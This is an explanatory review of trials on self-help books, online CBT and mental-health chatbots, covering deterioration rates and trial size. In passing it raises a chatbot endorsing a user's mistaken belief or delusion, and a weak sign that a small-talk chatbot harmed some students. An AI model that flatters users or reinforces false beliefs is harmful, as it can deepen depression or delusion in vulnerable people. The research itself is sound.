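In trials of online courses for depression, about one person in 11 got reliably worse while on a waiting list, in usual care or in another comparison group. So if one chatbot user in 20 became more depressed over two months, that would not by itself show that the chatbot was harmful. Trials of fixed self-help provide a baseline for judging chatbots because they measure how much fixed material helps on average and how often people get worse while using it. A few experiments have also looked for readers whom it harms.

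### The average benefit

Researchers usually express the benefit of a treatment as a standardised effect size, d or g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores after treatment divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. On the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5.4, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 2.7 points.

Books do well by this measure. *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms* (Morgan and Jorm, 2008) describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials that compared bibliotherapy with delayed treatment. The trials lasted seven weeks on average, and the pooled effect was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.94), or about four points on the PHQ-9. Participants ranged from adolescents to elderly people and usually had mild to moderate depression. Six trials of *Feeling Good* found a larger effect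 of 1.36, but they were small and of limited quality. Four other small trials found no significant difference between a book and individual therapy.

Online courses do less well. McCall, Hadjistavropoulos and Sundström (2021), in *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, pooled 34 trials of unguided internet CBT for depression and found an effect of 0.31, or 1.7 points on the PHQ-9. Leaving out trials at high risk of bias lowered it to 0.28. Also correcting for unpublished trials lowered it to 0.22, or 1.2 points. This second correction, called trim and fill, adds estimates of small trials with bad results, which are assumed to be unpublished if small trials with good results have no such counterparts. Courses for anxiety did better, with an effect of 0.45 and no sign of missing trials.

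### Why books appear to work better

The benefit was more than twice as large in the trials of books as in the trials of online courses, but the two sets of trials also differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

One difference is contact with a professional. Morgan and Jorm point out that every book trial involved a professional in some way. Linardon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, pooled ten trials that compared self-help with and without a professional's support, and the supported version did better by 0.26. If support helped as much in depression, it alone could explain more than half of the gap between 0.77 and 0.31.

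Self-help has a small effect when nobody contacts the participants. *Self-Guided Psychological Treatment for Depressive Symptoms* (Cuijpers, Donker and colleagues, 2011) included only trials in which nobody, not even a research assistant, contacted participants during treatment. The seven eligible trials had 1,362 participants and a pooled effect of 0.28. Six tested internet courses, and the seventh gave booklets to depressed patients of general practitioners. Dropping the booklet trial raised the average to 0.31, more than dropping any other trial did. That trial had only 96 patients, too few to show that paper works less well than a screen, but its result gives no reason to think paper works better.

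The choice of comparison group may matter too. The 17 book trials compared readers with people whose treatment was delayed, whereas many of the internet trials used usual care or an information website. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) note in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* that there is considerable evidence that waiting lists make treatments for depression look more effective than they are. It is unclear how much this contributes to the gap. McCall and colleagues found no difference between trials that gave the comparison group something to do, such as recording their mood, and trials that did not.

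A newer, broader analysis also gives a lower figure than the book trials did. *The effectiveness of self-guided interventions in adults with depressive symptoms* (Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues, 2024) pooled 92 trials of books, websites, apps, recordings and computer programs, with 16,706 participants. The overall effect was 0.53, and the effect in the 12 trials at low risk of bias was 0.43. One correction for unpublished trials, trim and fill, reduced the overall effect to 0.29, but another left it at 0.52. Computer programs had the largest effect, at 1.04, but only five of the 111 comparisons tested one.

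| Analysis | Material tested | Trials | Effect on depression | After trim and fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis described by Morgan and Jorm | Books, with some professional involvement | 17 | 0.77 | Not given |
| McCall and colleagues | Unguided internet CBT | 34 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Cuijpers and colleagues (2011) | Self-help with no contact during treatment | 7 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Tong and colleagues | Self-guided help in any format | 92 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

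The results behind the average of 0.53 vary widely. Tong and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new trial could lie between −0.16 and 1.22, so some programmes may do slightly worse than no programme for some groups. Effects reported in reviews of internet CBT vary almost as much. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions*, a 2024 review of reviews, covers 21 meta-analyses of depressive symptoms with effects from 0.11 to 1.20, and rates only six of them as high quality.

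It is also unclear whether people benefit when a programme responds to them. McCall and colleagues counted the features that designers use to keep people engaged, such as reminders, praise and content adapted to the individual. About half of the 37 programmes adapted some content to the individual, so internet CBT is not always as fixed as a book. Each extra feature was associated with a 0.04 larger effect on depression. This is only a correlation, and programmes with many features may have been better in other ways. Morgan and Jorm, however, cite a randomised trial in which a plain information website reduced depression about as much as web-based CBT.

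### How often people get worse

Morgan and Jorm report average effects for self-help books but not the share of readers who got worse. The best evidence on deterioration comes from self-guided internet CBT.

Karyotaki and colleagues obtained individual participants' original records from 13 of the 16 eligible trials. This let them calculate reliable change for each person, which they could not have done from published averages. The analysis included 3,805 people in six countries. Two-thirds of the participants were women, and the average age was 42. The comparison groups were on a waiting list, received usual care or no treatment, or did a placebo activity. Researchers measured symptoms again 6 to 16 weeks after assigning people to groups.

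| | Self-guided internet CBT | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Reliably worse, among people who gave a final score | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Worse by at least one point | 26.2% | 35.3% |
| Gave no final score | 28.4% | 22% |

Karyotaki and colleagues summarise the first row as an odds ratio of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.83. The odds of getting worse are the share of people who got worse divided by the share who did not, which is 5.8 / 94.2, or 0.062, for the course and 9.1 / 90.9, or 0.100, for the comparison groups. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second. About one fewer person got worse for every 30 offered a course.

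Pooling was necessary because single trials are usually too small to compare how often people get worse. In *Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Social Anxiety Disorder*, a 2024 trial in adolescents and young adults, 2 of 31 people (6%) got worse with the course, compared with 9 of 38 (24%) without it. With so few people, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

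Karyotaki and colleagues found that age, gender, education, employment, relationship status, anxiety and initial severity did not change the course's effect on deterioration. They had no data on how long people had been depressed or how many earlier episodes they had had, and suspect that both could matter. Among people offered a course, completing more modules did not make deterioration more or less likely. A belief feedback loop would cause more harm with more use, so this result is what one would expect from a course that can't adapt to the user's beliefs.

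The course may have harmed some people despite the lower rate, because the trials measure only the net result. Suppose nine out of 100 people would get worse without the course. If it prevented five of those cases but made two other people worse, six would get worse with it, and the course would still look protective.

### What happened to the people who dropped out

More than a quarter of the people offered a course never gave a final score. Someone might stop because the course upset them or because they already felt better, and few of the trials recorded why.

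Karyotaki and colleagues filled in the missing scores with a standard statistical method that assumes people who dropped out fared like people with similar profiles who stayed. The published percentages imply an estimated deterioration rate of about 5% among course dropouts, slightly below the 6.1% among people who stayed. If many dropped out because they were getting worse, the true rate would be higher.

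The result would hold if that assumption were moderately wrong, but not if it were badly wrong. Assuming that people who left the comparison groups fared like those who remained, the course would lose its advantage if about 17% of its own dropouts had got reliably worse, nearly three times the rate among people who stayed. The trials don't show that this happened, but they can't rule it out.

In small trials, a few participants with missing scores can reverse the result. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, a 2024 review, describes a trial in which one young person using the programme got worse (3%), compared with three in the comparison group (8%). When the researchers also counted everyone in the programme group with missing scores as worse, the number in that group rose to four (12.1%). In another trial, nobody who completed either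 condition got worse, but counting missing cases as worse gave 11% with the programme and 0% without. This is the most pessimistic assumption, and the truth is probably in between.

### Deterioration in ordinary services

Patients in routine care may fare differently from trial volunteers. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* (Etzelmueller, Vis and colleagues, 2020) covers 30 groups of patients who received internet CBT as part of their normal care. On average, 2.9% got reliably worse.

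The 2.9% rate in routine care is half the trial rate, but the two figures are not comparable. Patients in routine care had guidance on the content of the therapy, so a human was responding to them during the course. Karyotaki and colleagues cite a similar rate of 3.6% from trials of guided programmes. The routine-care studies also had no randomised comparison group, so they can't show how many people would have got worse anyway.

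The 2.9% average includes only studies that reported deterioration, and many don't. In the review of programmes for children and adolescents, only three of the 19 depression trials gave a deterioration rate. Karyotaki and colleagues cite evidence that only about half of psychotherapy trials report undesirable outcomes. If researchers are more likely to publish a low rate than a high one, the average will be too low.

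The German service GET.ON also backs its programme with human support. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* (2024) reports that 3.8% of participants deteriorated across all levels of guidance. When someone's symptoms worsen, the service refers them to more intensive care. A chatbot could do the same only if its makers gave it a way to detect worsening and somewhere to refer people.

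Deterioration rates also leave out milder drawbacks. In the study of repetitive habits cited in *Treatment Without Cost?*, besides complaints about a lack of personal relevance, 52% of users said that the programme lacked positive goals, 21% felt time or performance pressure and 16% felt ashamed of using it. In another study cited there, an analysis of written responses from users of an online programme, only 8% reported negative effects. The way researchers asked probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot might seem more relevant to the user than a fixed programme, but a person could feel ashamed of using either.

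### When fixed text makes a reader worse

The clearest experiment on harm from a self-help book tested a standard CBT exercise, in which readers write down negative thoughts and argue against them. Jarrett (2010), in *CBT-based self-help books can do more harm than good*, describes how the psychologist Gerald Haeffel recruited 72 students at risk of depression and randomly gave each of them one of three workbooks:

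- A traditional CBT workbook taught the links between thoughts, behaviour and mood, and had readers identify and re-evaluate their negative thoughts.
- A modified version was similar but left out the work on readers' own negative thoughts.
- An academic workbook taught study skills such as time management and memory aids.

The students used their workbooks for four weeks. Haeffel focused on students who ruminate, meaning they keep going over the causes and consequences of their low moods. Among ruminators whose stress had increased, those who used the traditional workbook had more depressive symptoms than those who used either of the others. Four months later, the traditional group as a whole tended to have more symptoms than the other groups. The stressed ruminators in that group still had the most symptoms, with scores in the moderate range for depression.

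Because the modified workbook was also a CBT workbook, the results suggest that the problem lay in the task of finding and disputing negative thoughts, not in self-help books in general. That task could plausibly backfire because a ruminator working alone may list negative thoughts but fail to answer them. Morgan and Jorm review experiments in which researchers asked depressed people to concentrate on their feelings and why they felt that way. This kept their mood low or lowered it further, whereas thinking about something neutral, such as the layout of a classroom, improved it.

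Only about 24 students received each workbook, and fewer still were both stressed and prone to rumination. Every student received a workbook, so the trial shows that the traditional one did worse than the alternatives, but not whether it was worse than no workbook. Haeffel also warned that the findings might not apply to people who are not students and that the study measured symptoms, not diagnosed depression.

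The evidence that positive self-statements cause harm is well known but weaker. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive self-statements*, tested the advice to repeat encouraging phrases about oneself. According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, 68 students in the first experiment, half with high and half with low self-esteem, spent four minutes writing down their thoughts and feelings. Half of each group also had to tell themselves "I am a lovable person" every 15 seconds, when a doorbell sounded.

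Students with low self-esteem who repeated the phrase felt worse than those who didn't, while students with high self-esteem felt slightly better after repeating it. In a second experiment, 116 students thought about either how the phrase was true of them or how it was both true and untrue. Those with low self-esteem felt worse if they focused only on how it was true. Wood suggests that people reject praise that is far from what they believe about themselves, and that failing to think only positive thoughts then feels like another shortcoming.

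The finding has not held up well. In *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, Flynn and Bordieri (2020) repeated the comparison between saying the phrase and saying nothing, this time with about 225 people. They found no difference in mood or self-esteem, whether people's usual self-esteem was high or low. A second study, with 237 people, compared affirmations with writing about personal values and also found no difference. The larger replication deserves more weight because only about 17 students with low self-esteem repeated the phrase in the original doorbell experiment.

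Neither line of research meets Lilienfeld's criteria for a potentially harmful treatment. Wood and colleagues measured feelings within minutes of the task, so they did not show lasting harm, and an independent team failed to replicate the effect. Haeffel's effect lasted four months, but it comes from a single trial with 72 students, and the criteria require independent replication. Haeffel's result is still a good reason to study rumination in larger trials, including trials of chatbots that teach the same exercise.

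*Recent developments in bibliotherapy for adolescent depression* (2025) cites research in which people with eating disorders often reported that narratives about the illness had a significant negative effect on them, while novels and memoirs on other subjects generally had neutral or good effects. These self-reports can't show how the same people would have fared without the books, but they suggest that the subject of a text can matter even when the text can't respond. Published accounts of suicide raise the same concern.

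### What clinicians and patients report

For *Negative effects of self-help materials*, Papworth, Ward and Leeson (2015) surveyed clinicians and patients by post and also interviewed clinicians. More than 18% of the clinicians surveyed had known self-help materials to harm patients. Between 12% and 24% of the patients reported negative effects, depending on how these were defined.

The first of these figures is a poor measure of the risk to each patient, because a clinician who has given workbooks to 500 people and seen one of them harmed counts the same as a clinician who has seen 50 harmed. The patients' figure is closer to a risk per user, but it comes from a small sample, and people who had a bad experience may have been more likely to return the questionnaire. The study also had no comparison group.

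The interviews are more useful because they suggest where problems arise. Clinicians talked about the patient's condition, some personality characteristics, the materials themselves and how the therapist had introduced them. Someone reading alone avoids the risk of a bad introduction, but also has no one to explain why the book might suit them or notice that it does not.

Researchers have worried about such effects for decades. In 1996, Forrest Scogin and colleagues reviewed the evidence for negative outcomes from self-administered treatments. Years later, Floyd, McKendree-Smith and Scogin wrote in *Remembering the 1978 and 1990 Task Forces on Self-Help Therapies* that there were not enough data to reach conclusions about the overall impact of self-help.

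### The people and books that trials leave out

Researchers often exclude the people most likely to come to serious harm. In the review by Etzelmueller and colleagues, 22 of the 30 groups excluded people with suicidal thoughts or intentions, even though these were ordinary services. Participants in the book trials usually had no other physical or mental health problem. Most of the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled recruited from the community, and people who answer an advertisement may differ from people who seek treatment. The 5.8% rate is therefore a baseline, over up to four months, for adults with depressive symptoms who volunteered for a trial. We can't use it to estimate how often a self-guided course harms someone with psychosis.

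The 5.8% figure also doesn't measure how often a course leads to a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, because Karyotaki and colleagues analysed only depression scores. The most severe cases involving chatbots are events of this kind, and their absence from the figure doesn't show that fixed programmes never cause them.

Trials exclude suicidal volunteers because researchers have a duty to protect them and shouldn't leave them on a waiting list. But bookshops don't screen their customers, so someone in crisis can buy the same workbook that a trial would have refused to give them, and no researcher will record what happens to them.

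Trials have also covered only a tiny part of the books on sale. Scientific American's *How to Protect Yourself against Bad Self-Help* (2014) reports the psychologist John Norcross's estimate that more than 95% of self-help books and programmes had never been scientifically tested. Norcross estimated that researchers had assessed about 50, while the article gives a total of more than 45,000 self-help books and apps, which would put the untested share closer to 99.9%. *Psychological Self-Help* reports that Rosen, Glasgow and Moore found only 15 well-controlled studies of the self-help books published between 1990 and 1999.

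Floyd and colleagues complain that publishers need no evidence that a book works before they sell it. The books that researchers choose to test are probably better than average. In the trials pooled by Tong and colleagues, 71% of the comparisons tested programmes that drew on CBT, an established treatment. A typical self-help shelf also holds books whose advice no clinician would recognise, and following a bad diet book for long enough can physically harm a reader.

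The most severe harm that Scientific American describes occurred at a self-help retreat in the Arizona desert in 2009. After a long fast, participants took part in a ceremony in an overheated sweat lodge. Three people died and 18 others needed hospital care. Scientific American attributes the harm to peer pressure and to a leader who alternately praised and rebuked people until their judgement weakened. Someone who hesitates over a dangerous fast recommended in a book has no leader there urging them to continue.

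Comparing the best-tested workbooks with whatever chatbot people happen to use would therefore be unfair to chatbots, and comparing a carefully supervised treatment chatbot with a random bestseller would be unfair to books. A trial that gives one group a tested workbook can show whether a chatbot is riskier than good written self-help. But for someone who would otherwise have picked up an untested book, the relevant comparison is with that book, and no figures exist for most such books.

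## Trials that set a chatbot against written self-help

In several randomised trials, some people got a chatbot and others got something to read or write. The chatbot users usually improved about as much as the others, and sometimes more. None of the trials showed that a chatbot caused more harm, but only one included regular questions about adverse events, and it was far too small to detect rare ones.

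### The same course as an app and as a workbook

That trial, by McFadyen and colleagues, is also the largest, and its two groups received closely matched content. The researchers recruited 540 adults in the United States with raised anxiety or depression scores through a website that pays study participants. They randomly assigned 322 of them to use Limbic Care, a generative chatbot app, and 218 to use a digital workbook. The analysis leaves out nine people in the workbook group who had also been exposed to the app.

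Each person chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep. The workbook and the app taught the same lessons and exercises in the same order. The workbook used text, pictures and boxes to fill in, while the app taught mostly through conversation. App users could also chat freely or follow a guided session, in which the app asked about a problem and then suggested an exercise for it. The researchers encouraged everyone to use the material four times a week, but paid them only for filling in weekly surveys.

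| Over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| People reporting any adverse event | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Adverse events per person | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

The GAD-7 is a seven-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The workbook group started about a point higher, so they had more room to improve. The difference in how fast the two groups improved was not statistically significant.

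People used the app nearly four times as long as the workbook but got no more relief on average. The gap in use had grown by the sixth week, when app users still averaged 5.2 minutes and workbook users half a minute. The true gap may be a little smaller, because 21 workbook users printed their copy and the researchers couldn't track reading on paper.

In both groups, people who used their material more improved faster. The material may have helped, or people who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep using it. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

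The company behind the app had reason to expect a better result. To set the trial's size, McFadyen and colleagues looked at patients in a British therapy service that offered Limbic Care, and found a difference of 0.8 points on the GAD-7 between those who had installed it and those who hadn't. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, a study of 244 patients in group therapy, also linked the app to better outcomes. In both cases the patients had chosen whether to use the app, and therapists had directed some of them to parts of it. When the app was assigned at random and used without guidance, the advantage disappeared. Comparing people who choose chatbots with people who don't can mislead about harm in the same way.

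### What the app's safety record covers

Participants reported any new adverse physical or mental health events in the weekly survey. These included injuries, infections, anxiety, work stress and family conflicts. Most would have happened whatever people were using, which makes it harder to identify any that the app caused.

The share of people reporting an adverse event was 1.3 percentage points lower with the app. By my calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.8 points lower to 7.1 points higher, so the result rules out a very large increase, but not an extra seven people in every hundred reporting an event.

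McFadyen and colleagues planned a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the results rule out a new treatment being worse by more than a margin set in advance. They analysed it instead as a superiority trial, which looks for a difference between the groups. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of safety than ruling out harm beyond a set margin. They also added a Bayesian analysis, in which the results were about nine times as likely if the two groups had the same rate of adverse events as if the rates differed. That is good evidence against a large difference but much weaker evidence against a small one.

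App users reported 190 adverse events, and the only complaint about the app in those reports was that it had not relieved one user's stress at work. Users could also rate their conversations. They marked one of the 1,222 they rated as harmful, and a therapist who reviewed it judged the app's behaviour benign. These ratings would be much better at revealing offensive or upsetting replies than flattery, since a user whose mistaken belief the app had endorsed would probably rate the conversation as helpful.

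Changes in PHQ-9 scores varied slightly less among app users (standard deviation 4.09) than among workbook users (4.55). They should have varied more among app users if the app had helped some people and hurt others. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 2% of app users and 4% of workbook users got worse by six points or more, roughly the threshold for reliable deterioration.

A serious weakness of that estimate is that McFadyen and colleagues removed nine people, five of them app users, whose scores on at least one scale had changed by an extreme amount. They thought such changes were probably measurement errors. This left 317 app users and 205 workbook users in the average changes. On the PHQ-9, the rule would remove anyone whose score rose by more than about ten points. Anyone studying harm would want to know what happened to those people, although removing outliers is a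 common way to keep extreme values from distorting an average.

The results also apply only to chatbots whose language model is supervised by other software. This software checks each message for signs of a crisis and directs the user to help if it finds any. It also checks the model's replies, and answers requests for therapeutic information from an approved library. McFadyen and colleagues credit this software for the app's safety record. They may be right, but the trial didn't test this because no group used the app without the software.

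Staff at Limbic, which makes the app, wrote the workbook, and nobody had tested it in an earlier trial. A poor workbook would make the app look better by comparison. The researchers modelled the workbook on materials from the British health service to reduce that risk, and people who used it improved as much as those who used the app.

The trial included few of the people most likely to come to harm. The researchers excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others, anyone already in therapy, heavy drinkers, people who used drugs more than weekly and people whose psychiatric medication had recently changed. Of 2,146 people screened, 682 qualified.

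Exposure was also light. The 322 app users spent a total of about 326 hours with the app, which one person talking to an assistant for two hours a day would reach in less than six months. The time figures exclude sessions of 93 minutes or more because the researchers suspected that people had left the app open. If some of those sessions were real conversations, they were the kind that should, in theory, be most dangerous.

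### A mindfulness course in three versions

The Limbic trial changed several things at once, so it can't show whether people used the app more because it conversed or because of how it organised the course. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly separated these explanations. Over 30 days, it taught 45 university students in China mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment first developed for people with borderline personality disorder and lasting suicidal behaviour. Everyone had the same core text, videos and exercises.

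One group of 15 used this material on a static website. Another 15 also had a general-purpose chatbot they could ask about it. The rest had the chatbot plus a structured coaching programme that set up practice scenarios from the student's own life, gave feedback and awarded points for progress. The target was four practice sessions a week.

| | Static website | Plain chatbot | Structured chatbot |
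|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Weeks in which students met the target | 53.3% | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Days with any practice | 12.6 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Typical number of user messages per conversation | None | 3 | 7 |

Students with the plain chatbot practised least. The groups were so small that this could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that being able to talk to a course is enough to make people use it more. Students in the structured group said the points motivated them, and a fixed website could award points too.

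The groups did not differ in how much their mindfulness or control of emotions improved. They also didn't differ significantly in how much their self-rated mood rose during a session. But when software scored how positive each message sounded from 0 to 10, the score rose by 4.3 points between the first and last message of a session with the structured chatbot and by 1.6 with the plain one. Ye and colleagues treat this as a change in language, because people can write more cheerfully at the end of a conversation without feeling much better. Judging a chatbot's effects from transcripts alone could therefore overstate them.

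This trial provides almost no evidence about harm. Ye and colleagues excluded students with a PHQ-9 score above 14 or any sign of suicidal thoughts, and they report no measure of adverse events. Three students dropped out, all from the chatbot groups, which the researchers attribute to personal or scheduling reasons.

### Older chatbots against books

Earlier trials mostly tested rule-based chatbots, which couldn't compose an elaborate new argument for someone's delusion. These trials are most useful for showing how much the results depend on the text given to the comparison group.

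*Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 148 students at a Chinese university to one of three activities for a week. One group used XiaoE, a CBT chatbot whose content came from psychologists. Another received a new article every day and an e-book, *I Had a Black Dog*, which describes depression from the sufferer's point of view. The third group talked to Xiaoai, a chatbot built for small talk, about set topics such as self-esteem.

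After a week, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.4 points with XiaoE and 1.4 with the e-book, but had not fallen with Xiaoai. After a month, they had fallen by 2.2 points with XiaoE, 1.0 with the e-book and 0.6 with Xiaoai. XiaoE's one-month advantage over the e-book was no longer statistically significant when the researchers assumed that people who had dropped out did slightly better than similar people who stayed. That assumption favours the e-book, because 17 of its 49 students had dropped out by then, compared with 5 of 49 in the XiaoE group.

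The e-book was a weak comparison for XiaoE. It explained depression but did not take readers through the same exercises, and half of the e-book group said they had read it only once.

This trial also produced the closest thing to a warning sign in these comparisons. During and after the trial, counselling psychologists identified five students as high risk and gave them counselling. Four had used Xiaoai, one had used XiaoE and none had read the e-book. If Xiaoai and the e-book were equally safe, a split as uneven as four to none would occur about 12% of the time. The Xiaoai group also started with higher depression scores than the e-book group (10.8 against 9.2). The imbalance is therefore weak evidence that Xiaoai, the small-talk chatbot, did harm, but it is a reason to record such cases carefully in trials of general-purpose assistants.

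A longer trial followed 83 university students for 16 weeks and compared a new therapy chatbot with minimal bibliotherapy. According to a systematic review, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Ongoing Psychological Interventions for Emotional Problems*, the chatbot reduced depression more, with a large effect of 0.83, and anxiety slightly more, with an effect of 0.30. Users also felt a much stronger bond with the chatbot than readers felt with their text, but some chatbot users complained that it was impersonal, rigid and repetitive. About a quarter of all participants dropped out.

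The chatbot's advantage disappeared when it was compared with a better book. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* (Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues, 2024) compared Fido, a Polish chatbot, with seven chapters of *Mind Over Mood*, an established CBT workbook. Fido identified distorted thoughts and questioned the user about them, while the chapters taught similar skills through written exercises. The 81 participants were aged 18 to 35 and had at least mild symptoms. Both groups had improved by similar amounts after two weeks and at a follow-up a month later. Developers of Fido ran the trial, and three of them hold stock options in the company that now sells it, so the result went against their interests.

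Karkosz and colleagues expected Fido to outperform self-help reading because an earlier chatbot, Woebot, had. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), 70 students used either Woebot or written self-help material for two weeks, and depression fell more with Woebot. Karkosz and colleagues point out that the reading material in that trial mostly explained mental health problems, while *Mind Over Mood* has exercises. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* (Klos, Escoredo and colleagues, 2021) also used educational reading, comparing a chatbot called Tess with a book about depression over eight weeks in Argentina. *Artificial intelligence in college students' mental health education*, a 2026 review, describes a Tess trial with modest improvements and a dropout rate above 50%.

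Chatbots tend to outperform reading about depression, but they have not outperformed a workbook that teaches the same skills. If a review pools both kinds of trial, the average advantage it finds for chatbots will depend on which comparisons it includes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews have often mixed comparison groups. On this evidence, someone who already owns a good CBT workbook has little reason to expect faster relief from a chatbot.

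### Loneliness and a one-sentence journal

Depression scores may not reflect a chatbot's effect on a person's relationships. Researchers at the University of British Columbia instead studied loneliness in 296 first-term students. Each student did one of three things daily for two weeks: chat with a generative chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to behave like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

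According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students were in a less negative mood after talking to a chatbot named Sam than after writing in a journal. But two weeks of talking to Sam did not reduce their loneliness more than journaling did. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 2% with Sam, 2% with journaling and 9% with texting another student.

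Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students returned empathy more often when their partner was a person. The researchers suspect that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else. That would explain why a chatbot that gives plenty of support can still fail to help, but the trial didn't test this directly.

The researchers rightly say the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. Talking to Sam left students no worse off on this measure than writing in a journal and gave some brief relief, but a student who would otherwise have texted a classmate was worse off. Reading a self-help book instead of texting would have the same drawback, though a book is less likely to feel like company. Feeling better after a chat could also lead someone to think the habit is curing their loneliness. Two weeks is too short to see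 whether people who think so drift away from their friends.

### Whether chatbots raise the dose

People don't always spend longer with a chatbot than with a book, but when they do, any harm that builds up with use has more time to develop. The Limbic trial is the best evidence that they sometimes do, because the researchers recorded use automatically in both groups and didn't pay participants for it.

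Readers of *Mind Over Mood* reported using it for 118 minutes over two weeks, compared with 79 minutes for Fido users. In the 16-week bibliotherapy trial, the chatbot group's adherence declined while the readers' rose slightly for the first eight weeks, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The plain chatbot in the DBT trial came last. However, fewer people dropped out with XiaoE than with the comparison e-book, and UBC reports that students were more likely to continue with Sam than with the journal after the study.

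Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Karkosz and colleagues asked people in five surveys over the fortnight how long they had spent, which may have reminded readers to open the book. Fido also often failed to understand its users, which was their most common complaint. Limbic's generative app could respond to almost anything and added tasks to a list on a schedule. A well-designed generative chatbot therefore probably raises the dose compared with a PDF, but a clumsy one, or a capable one with no structure, may not.

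Limbic's users spent 45 minutes longer with their material over six weeks than people given written self-help. Their symptom scores were no better on average, and they had no more adverse events. However, people who rely on an assistant for company may spend 45 minutes with it in a single evening.

### Which trials looked for harm

| Trial | People | Length of use | Match between chatbot and text | What researchers recorded about harm |
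|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limbic Care (McFadyen and colleagues) | 540 | 6 weeks | Same lessons and exercises | Weekly question on adverse events, with a check for serious ones |
| GenAI-DBT (Ye and colleagues) | 45 | 30 days | Same core material | No adverse events reported as an outcome |
| XiaoE (He and colleagues) | 148 | 1 week | Same daily themes, different content | Students whom counsellors judged high risk |
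| Therapy chatbot against bibliotherapy | 83 | 16 weeks | Different content | Symptoms and dropout, in the review's summary |
| Fido (Karkosz and colleagues) | 81 | 2 weeks | Similar skills | Symptoms and loneliness only |
| Sam (UBC) | 296 | 2 weeks | Chat against writing | Loneliness and mood, in UBC's account |

Symptom questionnaires can reveal harm, but only if researchers report how many people got worse. The papers on Limbic Care, XiaoE, Fido and GenAI-DBT all give average changes without a deterioration rate, so we can't directly compare their results with trials of self-guided internet CBT, in which 5.8% of people got reliably worse. The researchers could still calculate the rate from the individual scores they have.

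None of the trials measured whether users grew more convinced of a false belief, came to depend on the chatbot or sought more reassurance. A user could have developed any of these problems and still finished with a lower depression score.

The little evidence on whether chatbots delay treatment is reassuring. In the Limbic trial, both groups became more inclined to see a human therapist, with no difference between them. Fido's users said in interviews that it had encouraged them to start therapy, and two students in Ye and colleagues' interviews said something similar about their chatbots. These are intentions, and no trial checked how many people then made an appointment.

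### What trials of this size can rule out

No serious adverse event occurred among the 322 people who used Limbic Care. To see how much that proves, suppose each user's risk of such an event over six weeks is p. The chance that all 322 escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 322 times. The highest risk that the result leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

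(1 − p)³²² = 0.05, so p = 0.0093

The true risk for chatbot users could therefore be as high as 0.93%, or about 1 in 108, even though none of them had a serious event. If it stayed constant, a risk that high would affect nearly 8% of users in a year. For the 209 workbook users, who also had no serious events, the upper limit is 1.4%.

Even these limits are slightly too low, because the researchers may not have heard about every event. About 17% of app users did not complete the last survey, and people in hospital are less likely than most to fill in a questionnaire. Counting only the 267 who completed it raises the limit for the app to 1.1%.

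Comparing two groups takes more people. The standard formula for the number needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise in deterioration from 6% to 12%, the bracket is 0.162 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so n is about 350.

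| Rate with text | Rate with chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 6% | 9% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

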